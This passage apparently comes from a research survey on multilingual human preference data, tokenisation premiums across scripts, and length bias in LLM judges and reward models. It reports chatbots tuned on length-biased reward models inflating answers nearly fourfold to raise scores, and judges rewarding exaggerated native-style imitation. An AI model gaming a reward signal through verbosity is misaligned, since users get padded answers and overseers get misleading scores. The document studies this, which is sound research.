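*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of human judgments for testing LLM judges, allows ties and has much larger differences between languages. It contains 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. The researchers started with 125 English instructions and had 20 of them translated by hand into each of the other languages. Five models answered every instruction, which gives ten pairs per instruction.

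For each pair, one annotator chose answer A, answer B or a tie on each of five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and explained each choice in two or three sentences. In 10.2% of the pairs, the annotator preferred answer A on one criterion and answer B on another, a conflict that a single preference label would hide.

The team had 15 annotators and a lead, with native or near-native command of the languages. Each annotator completed five practice examples, then spent about 12 minutes on each pair. The work paid an average of $25 an hour. The lead checked the work in English, French and Spanish, while annotators checked each other's work in the remaining languages.

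| Language | Checked by | Pairs kept | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Lead | 1,242 of 1,250 | 52.4% | 46.5% | 85.7% | 96.0% | 13.8% |
| French | Lead | 103 of 200 | 4.9% | 95.1% | 89.3% | 99.0% | 4.9% |
| Spanish | Lead | 86 of 200 | 29.1% | 12.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| Norwegian | Peers | 174 of 200 | 64.9% | 24.7% | 69.0% | 87.9% | 10.9% |
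| Hindi | Peers | 200 of 200 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 46.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |
| Urdu | Peers | 200 of 200 | 41.5% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 99.0% | 33.5% |
| Yoruba | Peers | 200 of 200 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 92.5% | 16.5% |

Mikhailov and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute these differences to language alone, because the languages also differ in sample size, tasks and answering models. The task and model differences mainly involve English, which has extra tasks and answers mostly from older models. The other six languages share the same instructions and five models, so comparisons among them are better evidence of the effect of language.

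Annotators called 95.1% of the French pairs a tie on naturalness but only 12.8% of the Spanish pairs, even though the languages are closely related and the same lead checked both. The French annotators may well have understood the criterion differently, since it is hard to believe that five models write equally natural French in almost every case while their Spanish varies noticeably. The guidelines define the more natural answer as the more "human-like" one, which one person might take to mean free of errors and another to mean having a personal voice.

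Hindi and Urdu are a similar case. Their everyday spoken forms are close enough for speakers to understand each other, though they use different scripts and differ in formal vocabulary. Peers checked the work in both languages. The tie rate for naturalness is 2.5% in Hindi and 41.0% in Urdu, and for overall quality it is 2.0% in Hindi and 33.5% in Urdu. The models may well write better in one language than in the other, but this would explain the gap only if it made the five answers differ more from each other in Hindi than in Urdu. Differences between individual annotators could easily produce such a gap, since fifteen people covered seven languages, or about two per language, although some may have worked in several.

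The rejected pairs are further evidence that annotators' habits differ between languages. The guidelines allowed annotators to reject a pair if, for example, it needed specialist knowledge, took more than 15 minutes to fact-check or left them unsure. They rejected 114 of the 200 Spanish pairs and 97 of the French ones but none in Hindi, Urdu or Yoruba, although every language used translations of the same 20 instructions. Annotators could also reject a pair because a model refused to answer, so differences in the answers may explain part of the gap. Rejections also affect the number of ties, because a Spanish annotator who rejects every doubtful pair has fewer left to call equal.

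Truthfulness is the only criterion on which the share of ties divides clearly by who checked the judgments. Ties make up 85.7% to 98.8% of judgments in English, French and Spanish, which the lead checked, and 28.0% to 69.0% in the four languages that peers checked. The lead may have required stronger evidence before annotators could call one answer more truthful. Alternatively, models may make fewer factual mistakes in English, French and Spanish because those languages have a great deal of training text. The PRIMEAPE data cannot show which explanation is right, and because only one person labelled each pair, nobody can calculate agreement between annotators.

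HelpSteer3-Preference does not allow ties, which would hide any similar habits among its annotators. Those who thought two answers were equal would have had to choose −1 or +1, leaving their language with mild labels. When ties are allowed, however, tied pairs have no chosen answer. PRIMEAPE has 200 pairs each in Hindi and Urdu, of which 196 Hindi pairs and 133 Urdu pairs have a winner on overall quality.

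### Agreement across 47 language varieties

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) used a larger team with stricter preparation and got more consistent results. It collected 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties, including regional forms, such as the Spanish of Spain and of Latin America, and languages such as Hindi written in Latin letters. Labelers judged whether each answer read as if a local native speaker had written it.

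The researchers wrote prompt templates in English with gaps for local details, such as a holiday or a nationality. Native speakers from the region translated the templates and filled the gaps, and other speakers from the region judged the answers. At least three annotators rated both answers in each pair from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. One or two experts per language also labelled some examples and gave the other annotators feedback. The researchers used screening tests to remove unreliable annotators.

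Whitehouse and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it also works with any number of annotators and when some ratings are missing.

| Quality rated | Annotators | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 450 | 0.82 |
| Tone | 429 | 0.86 |
| Local tone | 530 | 0.83 |
| Local facts | 525 | 0.84 |
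| All four | | 0.84 |

That is nine to eleven annotators per variety for each quality, several times as many as PRIMEAPE had per language. Whitehouse and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.54 for Pariksha, the evaluation in ten Indian languages. They credit the difference to their detailed instructions, which break each quality down into concrete signs to look for. This is plausible, especially given the French ties on naturalness, but the comparison does not prove it because Pariksha used a scale from 0 to 2 and different questions. Nobody has labelled the same answers under both sets of instructions.

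MENLO shows that people working in dozens of languages can agree on something as subjective as tone. It also tests whether language models can stand in for human annotators. Whitehouse and colleagues tuned a small model to write more like a native speaker, then had people and an LLM judge trained on MENLO's human ratings compare its answers with the original model's in ten languages. Both preferred the tuned model, but people chose it in 55.7% of pairs and the original in 35.2%, while the judge chose the tuned model in 69.7% and the original in 9.6%. On the 1-to-5 scale, people rated the tuned model an average of 0.36 points higher than the original, and the judge rated it 0.86 points higher. The researchers suspect that LLM judges reward exaggerated imitations of native style.

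High agreement within each language doesn't show that annotators use the rating scale the same way across languages. Alpha and kappa measure how similarly annotators rate the same answers, and people who read only Korean never rate the same answers as people who read only Italian. If all the Korean annotators called a difference slight and all the Italian annotators called an equally large difference big, agreement would still be perfect in both languages. Testing for this would require bilingual annotators who rate matched pairs in both languages, or a set of carefully translated pairs that every group labels.

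## How long an answer is in different scripts

Comparing the lengths of two answers is easy when both are in the same language, but across languages the result depends on the unit of length, and no unit is neutral. Official translations of a text show this well because they are supposed to have the same content.

The table gives the length in five languages of a two-sentence text, Article 1 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. Character counts include spaces and punctuation. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, and the byte counts are for UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web.

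| Language | Characters | Words separated by spaces | UTF-8 bytes | Tokens relative to English, o200k | Tokens relative to English, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 170 | 30 | 170 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 44 | 1 | 132 | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| Korean | 87 | 20 | 219 | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| Russian | 160 | 26 | 293 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Hindi | 187 | 33 | 497 | 1.53 | 2.97 |

The Russian text comes from the United Nations' *Всеобщая декларация прав человека* (1948), and the Korean text from the copy of the declaration that South Korea's human rights commission publishes. The Chinese and Hindi texts come from *Zhongwen (Chinese)* and *Hindi (हिन्दी)*, two pages of Omniglot, an online encyclopedia of writing systems. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, calculated the token ratios from 27 articles of the declaration, not just Article 1. The o200k tokeniser is OpenAI's, used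 in GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family, and the other belongs to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

An answer in Korean has half as many characters as one in English, but 29% more bytes and, with the o200k tokeniser, 36% more tokens. Chinese answers have the fewest tokens of the five languages with only one of the two tokenisers.

### Characters, words and bytes

A Han character usually stands for one syllable with its own meaning. "Conscience" takes ten letters in English and two characters in Chinese (良心). Hangul, the Korean script, is an alphabet, but it groups the letters of each syllable into a block that computers treat as one character. Cyrillic, like the Latin alphabet, has roughly one letter per sound, so a text in Russian is nearly as long as the same text in English.

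The number of characters in a Hindi text depends on how you count vowels. Devanagari, the Hindi script, writes most vowels as small signs attached to the preceding consonant, and Unicode (the standard that gives every character a number) treats each sign as a separate character. Counted that way, Article 1 has 187 characters in Hindi, 10% more than in English. If each sign counts together with its consonant, it has about 128, 25% fewer than in English.

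Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces counts the Chinese Article 1 as one word. Languages that use spaces also differ in how much a single word expresses. Korean writes "in rights" as one word (권리에) because the particle attaches to the noun, and Russian has no articles. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) gives the example of Malayalam, where one word can contain a series of suffixes for tense, person and gender.

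A word limit can therefore be strict in one language and have almost no effect in another. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues limited the conversation before each pair of answers to 2,000 words. If they counted words by looking for spaces, hardly any Chinese or Japanese conversations would have reached the limit.

UTF-8 uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Han character, a Hangul block or a Devanagari sign. It gives shorter codes to characters with lower Unicode numbers, regardless of content. The Korean text takes 219 bytes, three for each of its 66 blocks and one for each of its 21 spaces and full stops. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found that length still differs more than fourfold between some languages when models read characters or bytes directly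 instead of tokens.

### Tokens

*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes how most current tokenisers are built. The developer starts with the 256 possible bytes as the vocabulary. A program then searches a large text sample for neighbouring pieces that often occur together, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. In a mostly English sample, "the" becomes a token almost at once. A Devanagari letter starts as three separate bytes, and if the sample contains little Hindi, the program may never merge all three, so one letter can take two or three tokens.

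The tokenisation premium puts a number on this:

premium = tokens in the translated text / tokens in the English text.

A premium of 2 means that the same content takes twice as many tokens as in English.

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues found that, with the tokeniser ChatGPT used at the time, languages in Latin script needed the fewest tokens and those in Cyrillic needed almost as few. Languages with a script of their own, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many.

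Newer tokenisers have reduced many of these gaps. Câmara measured a Hindi premium of 5.41 with OpenAI's 2023 tokeniser and 1.53 with o200k, released a year later. The Amharic premium fell less, from 9.99 to 6.76. In September 2026, *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured premiums for tokenisers in current use on about 2,000 sentences of professionally translated news.

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | Mistral Tekken | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
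|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.70 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.63 | 1.84 | 4.56 | 2.90 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 8.50 | 14.32 | 6.27 | 6.46 |

A language's premium depends on the tokeniser and the kind of text. The Hindi premium is more than three times as high with Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as with Google's Gemma 3. French needs more tokens than Chinese with every tokeniser here except Tekken, which comes from a French company.

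The English baseline also varies by tokeniser. Serval found that the one in Anthropic's current Claude models splits the English news into about 84,000 tokens, while the others split it into 52,000 to 54,000. The amount of English in a 500-token answer therefore depends on the model.

Some researchers report tokens per word instead, which can understate how many tokens a language needs for the same content. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports 1.22 tokens per word for English and 2.26 for Yoruba with o200k, a ratio of 1.85. Câmara's premium for Yoruba, measured on equal content with the same tokeniser, is 3.14. The two measurements used different texts, which may account for part of the gap, but a ratio per word also ignores any extra words that Yoruba needs for the same content. French shows the same pattern, with a ratio of 1.18 per word and 1.36 for news with the same content.

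#### Why the gaps persist

A language's share of the tokeniser's training text affects its premium. Serval trained small tokenisers on English and French, changing only the proportions. The French premium was about 1.8 with no French in the training text and 1.17 with 25% French. Adding more French than that did little to lower it further.

Balancing a tokeniser's training data across languages does not remove the gaps in token counts. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenisers on translations of the same text, with one language per script, and could not get equal token counts even with large vocabularies. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports a similar result for seven languages, each with its own tokeniser. Training on parallel text instead of ordinary text narrowed the gaps by a statistically significant but very small amount.

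Script affects how many tokens an answer takes, even when the language stays the same. Tamasheq, a Tuareg language of the Sahara, can be written in its native script, Tifinagh, or in Latin letters. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, found that its tokenisation premium is much lower in Latin letters. They also found that, among languages with few speakers, premiums were low for those in Latin script and much higher for the rest. This may be largely because languages in Latin script can reuse pieces that the tokeniser learned from English or Spanish.

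Part of the premium comes from the length of the text, not the tokeniser. The French news in Serval's test has 1.18 times as many characters as the English, so it would need 18% more tokens even if the tokeniser split both texts into pieces of the same average length.

### Token limits

Limits on how many tokens a model can read or write allow less text in languages that need more tokens for the same content. When Ahia and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, it could handle 4,096 tokens at a time. They wanted to show it worked examples before asking it to summarise a news article, but for most of the Telugu and Amharic articles, not even one example fitted.

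Current chatbots accept far more text, so this problem now arises mainly with very long documents. Serval calculates that a limit of 128,000 tokens holds 24% to 37% less content in French than in English. But limits in training are often much lower, such as the 4,096 tokens per example for the Llama-based reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference. With the Llama 3 premiums in the table, that limit holds the following amounts of content, measured in tokens of English:

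| Language | Content that fits in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|
| English | 4,096 |
| Chinese | 3,130 |
| French | 2,590 |
| Hindi | 1,560 |
| Khmer | 480 |

The earlier conversation takes up part of this space. Llama 3.1 uses 1.23 tokens per English word and 1.70 per French word, according to *The African Language Tax*. A conversation of 2,000 words, the most that Wang and colleagues allowed, leaves room for an answer of about 1,330 words in English but only about 410 in French. Few examples come near the 2,000-word limit, since the average conversation in their dataset has 2,638 characters, or about 450 English words. The shortage of space therefore affects the longest conversations, which may also be the most demanding.

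Developers may drop examples that are too long or cut off the end. Dropping them removes more pairs from languages that need more tokens for the same content. Cutting off the end can be worse, because the label still refers to the full answers. Suppose two Hindi answers are equally good until the last paragraph, where one of them recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. If the limit removes that paragraph, the reward model is trained to prefer one answer over the other, even though the remaining text contains no reason for the preference.

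A limit on output tokens can cut off Hindi answers earlier than English ones. Suppose a developer collects answers for a new dataset and stops each model after 500 tokens. With the o200k tokenizer, that is about 410 words of English. Hindi needs 1.53 times as many tokens for the same content, so a Hindi answer stops where an English one would have reached about 270 words. Annotators would rightly mark down an answer that breaks off mid-sentence, and the dataset would then understate the model's ability in Hindi.

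### HelpSteer3's short multilingual answers

Multilingual answers in HelpSteer3-Preference average 1,157 characters, compared with 1,734 in General, 1,700 in STEM and 2,101 in Code. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the non-Latin scripts of some languages, such as Chinese and Korean.

The scripts that shorten text substantially are those of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which together make up just under half of the multilingual part. "Non-Latin" is the wrong category for comparing length because it also includes scripts that shorten text little or not at all. The Russian version of Article 1 is only 6% shorter than the English one, and Hindi can be longer than English.

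The dataset's language shares allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap is due to script. The estimate below uses Article 1 for Chinese, Korean and Russian, applies the French ratio from Serval's news texts to all languages in Latin script, and assumes a ratio of 0.40 for Japanese.

| Language group | Share of multilingual part | Characters relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30.2% | 0.26 |
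| Korean | 10.4% | 0.51 |
| Japanese | 7.0% | 0.40 |
| Russian | 6.0% | 0.94 |
| Languages in Latin script | 46.3% | 1.18 |
| Weighted average | | 0.76 |

Translating the General answers into this mixture of languages would reduce their average length from 1,734 characters to about 1,320. That drop of roughly 410 characters accounts for about 70% of the 577-character gap between the General and multilingual answers.

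The result is sensitive to the ratio for Latin-script languages, which make up almost half of the data. Lowering the ratio from 1.18 to 1.10 raises the share of the gap that script explains to 82%, and raising it to 1.25 lowers that share to 61%. For script to explain the whole gap, languages such as French, Spanish and German would have to use about 3% fewer characters than English, but French news uses 18% more. Article 1 is also a very short sample, and real answers contain numbers, web links and code that are no shorter in Chinese. Wang and colleagues are therefore probably right that script is the main reason for the gap, but not that it is the only one.

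Wang and colleagues suspect that the multilingual part has simpler prompts, which could account for the rest of the gap. Answers in HelpSteer2-Preference, whose English prompts also come from ShareGPT, average 1,483 characters, 14% fewer than the General answers. Multiplying 1,483 by the same weighted average of 0.76 gives about 1,130, close to the actual 1,157. The match may be partly luck, because different sets of models wrote the answers in the two datasets, but script and simpler prompts together are enough to produce a gap of this size.

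Weaker models could also explain why the multilingual answers are shorter. Some of the models that wrote the answers were very small, such as a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters, and they may write less in languages they handle poorly. A single average for 13 languages cannot separate this effect from that of the prompts, but average lengths for each language and model would.

### Do models say less in some languages?

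PRIMEAPE offers some evidence that answer length varies by language, because five models answered the same 20 instructions in each of its six languages other than English. Mikhailov and colleagues report that all five wrote their shortest answers in Yoruba, measured in words separated by spaces. GPT-4o mini averaged 395 words in Norwegian and 229 in Yoruba, while Claude Sonnet averaged 137 in Norwegian and 106 in Yoruba.

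Word counts are not comparable between languages, but the instructions can be used to adjust for this. They have the same content in each language, so their length shows roughly how many words each language needs. The table gives the average answer length across the five models.

| Language | Words per instruction | Words per answer | Answer words per instruction word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 11.4 | 261 | 22.9 |
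| Spanish | 12.7 | 219 | 17.3 |
| French | 12.8 | 218 | 17.0 |
| Hindi | 13.8 | 185 | 13.4 |
| Urdu | 14.8 | 181 | 12.2 |
| Yoruba | 15.1 | 141 | 9.3 |

The Yoruba answers have the fewest words, even though the instructions took the most words to write in Yoruba. By this measure, the Yoruba answers contain about 30% less than the Hindi ones. The comparison of Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba is the most reliable, because annotators rejected no pairs in these languages. They rejected about half in French and Spanish, which may have changed the average. All of these ratios are based on only twenty short instructions, and a shorter answer can be better.

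The short Yoruba answers are more likely to come from the models' weaker command of the language than from a limit on output tokens. The models had much less Yoruba than French or Spanish to learn from. GPT-4o mini's Yoruba answers averaged 229 words, or about 520 tokens at 2.26 tokens per word, far below the several thousand that such models can usually write in one answer.

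## How answer length affects labels and reward models

Longer answers often win comparisons because they leave out less. Length bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. It does the most damage in a reward model, because a chatbot tuned on biased scores can raise them by writing more. HelpSteer3-Preference makes it possible to trace the effect of length from the labels to the reward models to the finished chatbots, separately for English and multilingual data.

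### Length in the labels

Chosen answers are longer than rejected ones in all four parts of the dataset, but Wang and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the multilingual part.

| Part | Chosen answers (characters) | Rejected answers (characters) | Chosen longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,803 | 1,659 | 8.7% |
| STEM | 1,785 | 1,614 | 10.6% |
| Code | 2,285 | 1,914 | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 1,130 | 1,091 | 3.6% |

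The two answers in a pair are normally in the same language, so a compact script such as Chinese shortens both by about the same factor and leaves the percentage gap in length unchanged. Script therefore does not explain why the multilingual gap is small. But the 3.6% gap is an average over 13 languages, and some of them may have a much larger gap.

The guidelines probably explain some of the differences. They say that the shorter of two equally good answers should win. This rule matters most where preferences are mild, so it may have narrowed the multilingual gap. Code annotators had to check whether programs contained enough comments, which favours longer answers.

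All four gaps are small compared with how much answers vary in length. The 145-character gap in the General part is about a ninth of the standard deviation. The gap is almost a third of the standard deviation in the Code part and about one twenty-seventh in the multilingual part.

Chosen answers also contain more Markdown, the marks that produce headings, bold text and lists. In the multilingual part, chosen answers have 263% more headings than rejected ones, a larger difference than in any English part, but only 6.9% more list items, the smallest difference of the four parts.

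### What the reward models learned

RM-Bench, an English-language test of reward models, separates correctness from style. For its chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the builders inserted an error (sometimes by changing a single word), and people checked both versions. Right and wrong answers come in three styles: concise, verbose, and verbose with Markdown.

Suppose a question asks how to clean a kettle with vinegar. The right answer says to rinse the kettle afterward, and the wrong one says there is no need. The pair is easy if the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted, hard if the wrong answer is, and normal if both have the same style. A bias toward longer answers raises a reward model's accuracy on easy pairs and lowers it on hard ones.

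Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from the same language model, one on the three English parts and the other on the multilingual part. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right answer higher.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | English-trained | Multilingual-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise | Verbose | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Concise | Verbose with Markdown | 54.9% | 76.7% |
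| Verbose | Verbose | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Verbose | Verbose with Markdown | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The English-trained and multilingual-trained models are equally accurate when the answers have the same style. When only the wrong answer is verbose, accuracy falls by 24.8 percentage points for the English-trained model and by 6.4 for the multilingual-trained one. When the wrong answer also uses Markdown, the English-trained model is only slightly more accurate than chance.

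The overall scores, 79.9% for the English-trained model and 82.4% for the multilingual-trained one, show little of this difference. The English-trained model leads on easy pairs (92.1% to 86.5%) and trails on hard ones (71.1% to 80.0%). Its average on hard pairs is higher than the three hard rows in the table suggest, presumably because the two calculations weight the subjects differently. The multilingual-trained model leads overall because of chat and safety questions, while the English-trained one is slightly better at mathematics and code.

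A gap of about 10% in the labels can have such a large effect because the error in an RM-Bench answer may be a single word, so the difference in quality is hard to detect while the difference in length is obvious. If a reward model gives the right answer a lead of 0.5 for accuracy but adds 0.1 for every 100 characters, a wrong answer that is 600 characters longer wins by 0.1.

Reward models trained on one part each show a similar pattern.

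| Trained on | Chosen answers longer by | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 22.9 |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 20.5 |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 41.8 |

Datasets with a larger length gap in their labels also have a larger difference between easy and hard pairs, except for General and STEM, which are close together. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, especially since they also differ in subject. The difference between easy and hard pairs also includes the effect of Markdown.

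### From the reward model to the chatbot

Wang and colleagues then tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with each reward model and, for comparison, with an earlier NVIDIA reward model trained on English data. They measured answer length on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and on Arena Hard. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each adjustment to the chatbot.

| Reward model | Steps | Learning rate | MT Bench (characters) | Arena Hard (characters) | Arena Hard (score) |
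|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1,828 | 3,020 | 62.4 |
| English-trained | 430 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6,920 | 10,203 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual-trained | 90 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,830 | 2,946 | 69.8 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,310 | 3,558 | 80.7 |

With the English-trained reward model, the chatbot's answers on MT Bench became almost four times as long. They were about three times as long as the average chosen answer in the Code part, which has the longest answers in the training data. Because the chatbot writes new answers throughout training, its answers can become far longer than any that annotators compared.

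When asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, the starting model wrote a tune and a short explanation. The chatbot tuned with the English-trained reward model added an introduction to the notation, notes on its choices, a list of software and tips for composing. An experienced musician might want only the tune, but Wang and colleagues argue that beginners may find these additions useful, and that many General annotators may have been beginners, since the General part required no expertise.

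Some of the improvement may reflect length bias, since LLM judges score both benchmarks. The run with the earlier NVIDIA model achieved a large improvement without such long answers, raising the Arena Hard score by 18.3 points while making answers 18% longer. The English-trained model added another 6.3 points, with answers nearly three times as long as in the earlier model's run.

This run also shows that RM-Bench results alone cannot predict how long a chatbot's answers will become. The earlier NVIDIA model scored 92.2% on easy pairs but only 48.0% on hard ones, a much larger gap than the new English-trained model's. Yet tuning with it lengthened MT Bench answers by just 26%, perhaps because the tuning stopped after 100 steps.

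The run with the English-trained model lasted 430 steps and the multilingual run lasted 90, but the English run's steps were smaller. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a rough measure of how far training could move the chatbot, and by that measure the English run went 1.9 times as far. At the higher learning rate, tuning with the English-trained model collapsed at around step 140. A fairer comparison would report answer length at several points in each run, or continue the multilingual run for longer.

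Formatting preferences in the multilingual labels evidently can carry over to the tuned chatbot, but not all of them do. After tuning, the chatbot used 43% to 117% more headings across the three benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, and fewer list items. This matches the labels, which strongly favour headings and hardly favour lists. However, chosen multilingual answers also have 76.5% more bold text, and the tuned chatbot used no more of it than before.

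### Is language responsible?

The multilingual labels also came from a different company than the General and STEM labels, and the prompts came from an older source. HelpSteer2-Preference helps narrow down the causes because it is in English but is about as small, has similarly mild labels, and draws its prompts from the same source as the multilingual part. A reward model trained on it, from the same starting model, scored 91.0% on easy pairs and 64.5% on hard ones, so a small dataset with mild labels and older prompts is not enough to produce the multilingual-trained model's resistance to length. The language and the company remain possible causes.

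The test language matters too, because RM-Bench and the chatbot benchmarks are in English, while the multilingual training data contained no English preference pairs. The model trained on that data may have learned to judge correctness in a way that carries over to English, while any preference it learned for long French or Korean answers may not carry over. Testing this would require concise and verbose versions of right and wrong answers in those languages.

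Adding multilingual pairs to English ones helped little. A reward model trained on all four parts scored 71.9% on hard pairs, compared with 71.1% for the English-trained model, and its overall score was lower. The multilingual pairs have little weight in that mixture, but more French data would not remove a length preference if the network learns it separately for English text.

The multilingual-trained model is resistant to the influence of answer length, but it scored lower than the English-trained model on JudgeBench (69.4% versus 73.7%), which tests whether an evaluator can identify correct answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

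The difference also shrinks when the reward model writes a critique before giving a score. Among critique-writing versions, the one trained on the English data scored 72.1% on hard pairs and the one trained on the multilingual data scored 75.1%, a gap of 3 points instead of 9. Both started from a different language model, one trained to reason, so the critiques may not be the only cause of the smaller gap.

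### Length bias in seven languages

PRIMEAPE gives direct evidence on several languages, but for LLM judges rather than trained reward models. Mikhailov and colleagues had twelve judges, most released in 2024 and 2025, compare each pair of answers in both orders. The middle two columns below show how often people and judges favoured the longer answer, averaged over the five criteria, with a tie counted as half. The last column covers cases where people called a tie and the judge did not.

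| Language | People favour longer | Judges favour longer | Judge picks longer when people call a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| French | 60.5% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% | 79.4% |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% | 74.9% |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% | 53.6% |

The last column comes closest to measuring length bias, because people saw no difference in quality between the answers. An evaluator that ignored length should pick the longer answer about half the time. The judges are close to half in Yoruba but far from it in Spanish.

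The Spanish figure is uncertain because it averages five criteria, and annotators called only about five of the 86 Spanish pairs a tie on overall quality. Yoruba has more ties, but the judges are weaker in it, and two of the twelve seldom produced a usable verdict. Judges that handle Yoruba poorly might choose almost at random, which would also give a figure near 50%. However, the judges kept 65.6% of their Yoruba verdicts when the order of the answers changed, close to the 64.8% average for all languages, so random choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

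#### When people prefer long answers too

Across all languages, judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. The gap between judges and people grows with the difference in length. In ratings of overall quality, it is close to zero when the lengths differ by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one answer is at least twice as long as the other.

In Hindi, people favoured longer answers even more often than the judges did. GPT-4o mini wrote the longest answers in all six languages other than English, so people may have preferred its answers partly for reasons other than length. If so, a correction that removed the whole effect of length would also remove some of what Hindi speakers value.

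Labelling habits also affect the comparison between languages. On overall quality, the longer answer's win rate was 86.7% in Hindi and 68.5% in Urdu, counting each tie as half a win. But Urdu annotators called a third of the pairs a tie, which pulled their figure towards 50%. Leaving out ties gives about 87% and 78%, which roughly halves the gap.

A judge's preference for longer answers can vary by language. GPT-5 favoured longer answers 4.4 points less often than people did in English and 12.4 points more often in Spanish. The Spanish sample is small, but if the difference is real, a correction tuned on English could move GPT-5 further from people's preferences in Spanish.

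#### Indian languages and Russian

*Pariksha* covers India more broadly, with 21,690 comparisons in ten languages. Three people and a GPT-4 judge compared each pair. Both slightly favoured longer answers, people a little more than the judge, which agrees with the Hindi result in PRIMEAPE. When the lengths differed by 40 to 100 words, the judge chose the longer answer about 60% of the time.

The preference for longer answers weakened when the length difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that very long answers from weak models contained gibberish. They pooled all ten languages and counted words, although 100 words of Malayalam usually convey more than 100 words of Hindi. The point at which extra length stops helping may therefore differ between the languages.

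*REPA* (Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges on Russian answers from small open models. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer in 34.2% to 51.5% of cases. A figure below 50% does not necessarily mean a preference for shorter answers, because judges could also call both answers good or both bad. If a judge did so in 30% of cases and split the rest evenly, it would choose the longer answer in 35% of all cases.

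GigaChat Lite and GigaChat Pro, the only two judges above 50%, must have chosen longer answers more often than shorter ones. This does not prove bias, since the longer answers may have been better. The other six judges may have chosen either longer or shorter answers more often.

#### Evaluators that penalise length

Programs that evaluate machine translation can have the opposite length bias, giving longer translations lower scores. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six programs that score a translation without comparing it with a human one. They took professional translations from English into ten languages, assumed they had no errors, and lengthened each passage from one segment to five. Every program gave the longer passages lower scores in every language. MetricX-24, a Google program trained on human ratings, lowered its scores by 4 to 8 points out of 100,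 as much as the standard human scoring scheme deducts for one or two minor errors.

The cause appears to be that MetricX-24's training data contained few long translations without errors, so the model learned to associate length with mistakes. Adjusting for length during training largely removed the effect. Reward models trained on preference data learn the opposite association, because longer answers win more often in that data.

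In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared shorter and longer wordings of the same translation that two bilingual annotators had judged equally good. On average, the trained programs chose the shorter version in 50.4% to 60.4% of cases. Two LLM judges showed almost no preference, while a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the longer version 58% to 59% of the time.

For translations from English, MetricX-24 chose the shorter version in 47.3% of German pairs and 63.7% of Arabic pairs. Each translation direction had only about 90 pairs, so the margin of error is around 10 points and these figures are weak evidence of a difference between languages.

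### Why a penalty per token treats languages unequally

A simple remedy for a preference for long answers is to subtract a fixed amount for each token:

adjusted reward = reward − 0.001 × number of tokens.

Suppose one answer deserves a score 0.1 higher than another but is 30% longer. In English, the shorter answer has 200 tokens and the longer one 260. The penalties differ by 0.06, so the better answer still scores 0.04 higher.

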